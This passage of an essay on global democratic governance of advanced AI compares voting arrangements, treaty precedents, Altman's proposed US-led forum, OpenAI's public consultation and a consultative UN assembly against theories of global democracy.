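Forum reader Ebenezer Dukakis replied that this worry applies inside democracies too, since a faction could multiply within a country and capture its government. That is a fair point, and fixing each country's share of the votes would not prevent such a takeover. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion over time, which is one reason they want the arrangement to be temporary.

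However, temporary shares can be hard to change. In 2010, governments agreed to give China and other growing economies more votes at the International Monetary Fund. The United States had enough votes to block the change, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect in January 2016. An AGI project would be harder to renegotiate than a lending fund, because the members with the largest shares would have a superintelligence working for them.

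### Agreeing before anyone has won

Supporters of global institutions can reply that consent should be easier to get before anyone knows who will win, because a government that might lose the race has a reason to accept rules that bind the winner. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an encouraging example. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no country could claim the Moon when neither knew which of them would land people there first. The Americans did so two years later, and although they planted a flag, they did not claim any territory.

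The companies have a similar incentive. Borenstein and Peltz report that Altman and Amodei told the Security Council AI's power should not be concentrated in one company or country. They may well believe it, but each also has to consider that the other's company might be the one that ends up with that power. Davidson similarly argues that China, which is behind, could gain from a deal that gave it a larger role in governing AI.

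Uncertainty about who will win does less to encourage a deal when the leading country feels confident, as American officials evidently do. It also makes some deals more attractive than others. The Moon treaty required both sides to give up the same thing and created no body to overrule them. An American president worried about losing to China would probably want limits on both countries, with inspections. A parliament in which neither country had a veto would be an odd way to guard against losing, because its members might vote to share American technology with China.

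### What allies could withhold

Several countries make things that American AI developers cannot easily replace. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a German firm supplies the machines' mirrors. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and many of the chemicals. Taiwan, which is not among the eight likely members, manufactures most of the leading chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think other countries might get access to a government-led project by threatening to cut off such supplies.

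So far the United States has mostly pressured its allies, rather than being pressured by them. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China after the United States urged them to. Both countries depend on American military protection, and the most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML use a light source from San Diego. An ally acting alone would be badly exposed to American retaliation. Several acting together would be harder to punish, but each would be tempted to make an early private deal with the United States.

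Timing also limits the threat. Stopping shipments of memory would hurt within months, but stopping shipments of new chipmaking machines might take years to reduce the supply of chips. Neither would shut down the data centres already running. Davidson told Gultasli that the most destabilising kind of AI progress would come from better software alone, which needs no new chips and might go unnoticed by outsiders. The allies' leverage is therefore greatest now, while a project still needs each new generation of hardware, and could shrink rapidly if AI starts to redesign itself.

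Even successful pressure would probably not produce a parliament. A Dutch government that risked ASML's business to gain influence over AGI would ask for a seat for the Netherlands. It could demand seats for Kenya and Bolivia as well, but it would have to explain to Dutch voters why it had used its bargaining power to help other countries.

### Starting without Washington

Willing countries could create a parliament by treaty and let the United States join later. The International Criminal Court began that way. It opened in 2002, after 60 countries had ratified its statute, and more than 120 eventually joined. The court has been able to act without American membership. In March 2025, for example, the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague.

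The International Criminal Court has never tried an American. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use all necessary means to free any American the court detained, and over the following years the US government got about 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over to it. In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, whose investigation in Afghanistan covered the conduct of American forces. President Biden lifted them in 2021. Later that year her successor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the American cases low priority, citing limited resources.

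The US sanctions that followed the International Criminal Court's warrant for Netanyahu are the most worrying precedent for an assembly dealing with AI. They cut the court's officials off from American banks and companies. Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025, and that autumn the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative. A parliament that tried to restrain an American AGI project might also rely on American cloud services, and by then perhaps on American AI to translate its debates.

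The court also has an advantage that a parliament would lack, because it claims authority over Americans only when they are suspected of crimes on a member's territory, where that member can arrest them. A training run in Texas takes place only on American territory. A parliament of willing countries could pass binding rules on which AI systems their citizens may buy, and a large enough market might persuade American companies to change a model. This would give the parliament bargaining power over the project, but no right to take part in its decisions.

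Much would depend on which countries joined, and a recent UN vote shows how hard it could be to recruit them. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The text mainly affirmed that the UN should bring countries together to discuss civilian AI, yet the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada objected, and Japan voted against it. Some objections concerned procedure, and a draft from another country might have done better. Still, an assembly without the United States would badly need Europe and Japan, which have much of the remaining money, market power and chip technology.

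### Votes for investors and seats for partners

MacAskill and Hadshar use Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network, as an example of an interim arrangement that governments later renegotiated. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat started with about 61 per cent of the vote. Comsat could decide ordinary matters alone, but important decisions also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent of the vote. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent.

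An AGI project built on this model would give foreign investors a vote, the third grade of institutional voice, and enough of them voting together could block a major decision. That is more than any existing arrangement offers them. But they would have to buy their votes. If the project cost $500 billion, Kenya would get 0.2 per cent of the votes for a billion dollars, a very large sum for its government. Most of the world's people would live in countries with almost no say. In the other countries, governments or companies would cast the votes, so opposition parties would be left out everywhere. China might stay out of the project, as the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat.

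The United States also needed partners for Intelsat in a way it may not need them for AGI. A satellite telephone network is of little use unless someone abroad builds a station to receive the calls. An AGI project needs foreign chips and would benefit from foreign customers, but a model can work without any other government's cooperation.

In July 2026, Altman proposed something looser, a forum led by the United States. SiliconANGLE reports that government representatives, independent experts and others would set standards, assess the capabilities and risks of AI, and act as a check on the laboratories. Countries and companies that joined and followed the rules would get access to the technology. He cited aviation safety, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. He did not settle who would enforce the standards, which is a serious gap because outsiders cannot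 easily tell what a company is training inside a data centre.

Partner governments would at least be consulted, and they might get a vote on standards if the forum's rules allowed it. Countries that refused the rules could lose both their seat and access to the models, so Washington could use membership to reward its friends. The plan does not include elected representatives of the public, whom Altman had wanted on OpenAI's board ten years earlier. He now wrote that everyone on Earth should "determine for themselves how best to use" AI, but this would not give them a say in whether to build it.

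## Global democracy as a standard for judging other arrangements

Nobody can currently offer people outside the United States a world parliament that could restrain an American AGI project, but those people can still use the idea of one to judge what governments and companies do offer. *Global democracy and feasibility* (Erman and Kuyper, 2020) compares an ideal theory to a model of a power plant. The model omits much and generates no electricity, but engineers can use it to design the real plant's control system.

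### What people can do with an ideal they cannot reach

One use of global democracy as a standard is to identify what existing arrangements lack. The UN's Global Dialogue is a clear improvement on 2024, when no universal forum on AI governance existed. It still clearly falls short of giving everyone a say over AGI, since no developer has to submit its plans. Both comparisons are fair, but only the one with the ideal suggests what to ask for next.

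Under the ideal of global democracy, everyone whom a decision seriously affects should normally have a say, so whoever leaves people out must justify it to them. A government might argue that AI is developing so fast that it has no time to consult 190 countries. That is a real reason to leave people out, but only for as long as the emergency lasts.

Ranking the available options is harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen wanted theorists to compare arrangements with one another instead of aiming at one perfect model. He also warned that the option most like the ideal need not be the best. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. Similarly, a treaty that let thirty governments stop a dangerous training run would look less like a parliament than an elected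 world assembly that everyone ignored, but most people endangered by the run would prefer the treaty.

Sen thought people could compare arrangements without a picture of a perfect one, and often they can. For example, they can see that a published testing framework is better than a secret one without having a theory of the perfect state. But they do need some idea of what makes one arrangement more democratic than another, and theories of global democracy can supply that.

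Global democracy can serve as a standard even if it is a distant ideal. Under Valentini's conditions, the ideal must be desirable, not shown to be infeasible, and reachable without unacceptable moral harm. Erman and Kuyper add that principles for different periods should face different tests. They sketch two long-term principles, that people significantly affected by a public decision deserve due consideration and that people subject to a system of laws should have an equal say in its basic form and aims. These principles need only be compatible with human nature and reachable from the present.

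For now, they propose that anyone with a "rightful capacity" to reduce inequalities of power in global decisions should use it. To qualify, an organisation needs justified aims, the ability to include people who have been wrongly left out, and power it did not build through wrongdoing. The principle has to be at least partly achievable within a couple of generations, using current resources. That timescale may be too slow for AGI, but the principle is a better guide to what campaigners should do next year than a blueprint for a world parliament.

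Erman and Kuyper also argue that a theory that requires too little of people is no longer a theory of democracy. If a practice such as slavery fails the democratic standard, we should abolish the practice rather than redefine democracy to allow it. By the same reasoning, nobody should call the present arrangements for AI democratic just because they are the best available.

### From complete models to separate values

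Theorists of global democracy used to argue mainly about complete models, such as cosmopolitan democracy and a world state. Many now look at separate democratic values and ask how far an institution fulfils each. Five come up often:

- Inclusion: whether everyone with a serious stake has some way to take part.
- Equality: whether the people taking part have equal influence.
- Accountability: whether decision-makers must explain themselves, and whether anyone can punish or replace them.
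- Transparency: whether outsiders can find out what is going on.
- Deliberation: whether people exchange reasons, and whether a good argument can change the result.

This approach lets people look for democracy outside parliaments. Little and Macdonald (2013), in *Pathways to global democracy?*, argue that both sides of the debate had idealised national democracy and then asked whether the world could copy it. They look instead at imperfect democratic practices that survived in unpromising settings. In Northern Ireland, parties with a long history of conflict agreed in 1998 to share power. In the supply chains for goods such as coffee, campaigners have pressed companies to accept outside rules. The supply chains are closer to the situation with AI, because private companies hold the power.

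The approach also answers an objection by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane. Democratic standards were developed for states, which claim a right to rule and punish disobedience. Most global bodies do neither, so it seems odd to demand that they be democracies. Held and Maffettone reply that democratic values can apply without democratic procedures such as majority rule. National democracies already do this with judges and central bankers. The UN's scientific panel would be less useful if governments voted on its findings, but people can still expect it to publish its evidence and include experts from poor countries.

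Deliberation has attracted particular interest because it seems to need no world elections. According to Earth System Governance's *Should democracy go global*, John Dryzek and Jonathan Kuyper used deliberation to answer Keohane's complaint that democracies neglect future generations and interests spread thinly across many people. They agreed that elections can make this neglect worse, but thought democracy could also mean an inclusive exchange of reasons. However, people may still disagree after deliberating, and somebody would then have to decide, for example, whether an AGI training run goes ahead.

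The general danger of judging an institution by separate values is that it can do well on several of them and still leave the people it consults with no power. In 1892 Britain let members of India's legislative councils discuss the budget and put questions to officials, but they could not vote on the budget or ask follow-up questions. An assessor with a checklist could have recorded progress on transparency, accountability and deliberation, even though Britain still ruled India.

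Dingwerth (2014), in *Global democracy and the democratic minimum*, complains that assessments of international bodies are often "very formalistic", giving credit for admitting campaign groups, putting documents online or setting up a global parliamentary assembly. Erman objects more broadly to treating democracy as a sum of separate values, because each depends on the others. If people can see a decision but can't influence it, for example, transparency only makes them better informed. Dingwerth still sees some use in separating the values, because it shows where they conflict, as they would over secret ballots in a UN assembly.

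A list of values also lets everyone choose the one that suits them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for an inclusive system centred on the UN. Its stated aims also include safety, clear responsibilities and authoritative governance, but not elected representation. Erman and Furendal point out that AI companies often talk about "democratising" AI when they mean letting more people use it.

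Dingwerth concludes that existing global institutions are democratic enough. He would rather spend money on health, education and basic needs so that weaker members of global society can make real use of those institutions. This argument is somewhat convincing for bodies that make decisions, because a Malawian trade official with good lawyers can win a case that she would otherwise lose. It is less convincing for AGI, since even the best-prepared delegation to the Global Dialogue cannot vote on a training run there.

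### Companies that consult the public

Erman and Furendal use the distinction between having democratic values and democratic authority to assess AI companies. They identify three kinds of influence that organisations outside government can have. Epistemic authority comes from knowledge that others trust, market authority from economic power, and moral authority from pursuing aims that people generally admire. AI companies have plenty of epistemic and market authority, but neither entitles them to decide on behalf of anyone else.

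Erman and Furendal argue that this requires people to authorise the decision-maker. People can do so directly, as European voters do when they elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, when a body they have authorised delegates a task. Erman and Furendal's example of delegation is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors the laws of war under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. The example is imperfect because dictatorships have also ratified the Conventions. Still, the Red Cross has a mandate from other countries' governments, which no AI company has.

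Congress could delegate powers to an AI company, but that authority would come only from American voters. Companies can still serve democratic values by being open and answering criticism, as long as they are not "ethics washing", or making a show of principle to win customers' trust.

OpenAI's public consultation is a good test of the argument. OpenAI says in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The roughly 1,000 people it consulted largely agreed with its Model Spec. The company does quite well on transparency, since it publishes the rules so that outsiders can "examine, question, and improve" them (*Our approach to the Model Spec*).

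OpenAI's survey does less well on the other values. If OpenAI had chosen its respondents in proportion to population, about seven of them would have been Kenyans. A survey also records people's opinions without requiring them to argue with one another. And respondents could not remove a rule that OpenAI wanted to keep. Agreeing with OpenAI's rules is no substitute for the power to remove them. Danes, for example, might approve of most German laws without wanting Germany to make laws for Denmark.

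Suppose OpenAI asked a random sample of a million people every year and always did what most of them wanted. Its decisions might follow public opinion more closely than those of many parliaments. Erman and Furendal would still say that the company lacked democratic authority. This matters because OpenAI could ignore any result it disagreed with without violating anyone's rights.

OpenAI could still answer their argument by giving an elected body the final say over its models' rules, under a charter the company could not change alone. That body would then have the authority, and the company would carry out its decisions. The elected board that Altman once planned might have worked like this.

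Until then, under Erman and Kuyper's short-term principle, companies have a more modest duty to help excluded people take part. They have the money and technology to do so, though it is debatable whether they gained their power fairly. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

### Three arrangements compared

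The same values can help judge three arrangements for AI: the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, the US-led forum that Altman proposed, and a consultative UN assembly with a right to question developers. Only the panel and the Dialogue exist, so judgements of the other two depend on how governments would design them. The table is based on the generous assumptions that partner governments would get a vote on the forum's standards and that American law would oblige developers to answer the assembly's questions.

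| | UN panel and Global Dialogue | US-led forum | Consultative UN assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Good for governments, since nearly 170 took part; poor for opposition parties | Poor, because countries that reject the rules stay outside | Good, because opposition parties get seats, though not where there is no opposition |
| Equality | Fair between states, since all may speak; poor between people | Poor, because the United States leads and can limit access to models | Fair, because large countries get more seats, but fewer per inhabitant |
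| Accountability | Poor, because developers need not answer | Fair, because the forum checks laboratories, but enforcement is unsettled | Fair, because developers must answer, but the assembly cannot punish them |
| Transparency | Good on published science; poor on unreleased models | Uncertain, because members might see more but have to keep it secret | Good if hearings are public, though companies would cite trade secrets |
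| Deliberation | Fair, because the range of views is wide but time is short | Fair, because experts can go into detail but fewer countries take part | Good, because members can disagree with their own governments and work in committees |
| Grade of voice over an AGI project | None over particular decisions; information and consultation on AI in general | A vote on standards, for partner governments only | Information and consultation, through delegates from every region |

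The assembly does better on most of the values. It is also clearly better than the Dialogue, since it would add opposition politicians and make developers answer questions without removing anything. It would also have more time. The first Dialogue lasted two days, but giving each of its 4,200 participants one minute to speak would have taken 70 hours.

The comparison with the forum has no such clear winner. Little and Macdonald judge institutions by two basic values, political control and political equality, which conflict here. The forum would give a few governments some control over safety standards, while the assembly would give many more people a fairer hearing but almost no control. Japan's government would probably prefer the forum, but an opposition politician in Kenya would have good reason to prefer the assembly. Adding up scores would hide this conflict, and the total would depend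 on how much weight the assessor gave each value.

The forum might also be more open than its membership suggests. Erman and Kuyper cite research showing that international organisations with more democratic members give campaign groups better access. A forum made up mostly of democracies could therefore hear from critics whom some governments at the UN would rather exclude.

Governments do not have to choose only one arrangement. Tallberg and colleagues describe AI governance as a patchwork of overlapping bodies with no central institution, so the comparison is most useful for identifying what each body lacks. The forum could publish its assessments of models and offer seats to countries that depend on those models but have little bargaining power. The Dialogue could ask developers for written answers to governments' questions. It could also include ordinary people, as the Citizens' Track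 on AI proposes. This campaign, which published recommendations for the next Dialogue in July 2026, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Its plans would improve inclusion and deliberation but would not by themselves give anyone a say over a training run.

### Whether a standard changes anything without enforcement

Sceptics doubt that any of these judgements matter. Realists think international institutions reflect what powerful states want, and that a bad score for democracy would not oblige the United States to change a forum it controlled.

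Research on international organisations suggests that criticism affected them even though nobody could force them to be more democratic. A study by Matthias Ecker-Ehrhardt, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, links the adoption of transparency by 48 organisations between 1950 and 2015 to scandals and public criticism. Another study, of 20 organisations between 1980 and 2011, found that they increasingly justified their authority in democratic terms, especially when they faced public attention and protest. A third found strong pressure for equal representation in the secretariats of 35 UN bodies.

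These changes mostly concerned documents, language and staff, which are easier to concede than votes. Countries that ask for a fairer system do not always help bring it about. Research on global finance found that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had made democratic reform less likely. An AGI project might also need the goodwill of only one government, whereas an international organisation depends on the goodwill of many.

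However, AI companies depend on customers, employees and legislators, and they have made public promises. OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" first among its five principles. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, takes up the company's call for democratic decisions about AI and argues that such decisions matter most where whole communities share resources, such as the electricity that data centres use. Critics can invoke such a promise even if the company made it for show.

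Something similar happened after 1975, when the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement that included human rights commitments no court could enforce. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague set up groups to record their governments' violations. The authorities jailed many members, and by 1982 the Moscow group had disbanded. But the groups gave foreign governments evidence to raise with Soviet leaders, and Václav Havel, a founder of the Czechoslovak group, became his country's president in 1989, fourteen years after the signing. Historians disagree about how much the agreement contributed to this change.

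The sceptics also worry that a very high standard could discredit modest gains. If everything short of a world parliament counts as a failure, a rule requiring laboratories to report accidents may look worthless, although it could save lives. Populist leaders could also quote a harsh assessment of the UN's scientific panel as a reason to abolish the panel. They would be applying the standard selectively, since people outside the United States have even less say over a company's board or the White House than over the panel.

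Critics can avoid much of this harm by judging a proposal against what would otherwise happen as well as against the ideal. An accident-reporting rule is a large improvement on no reporting but only a small step towards giving people a vote, so critics can consistently support it for the first reason and criticise it for the second. Indian politicians treated the councils of 1892 similarly. Gopal Krishna Gokhale used the budget debates to attack the salt tax, which fell hardest on the poor, and the government cut it in 1903. He continued to ask for self-government, which India did not gain until 1947.
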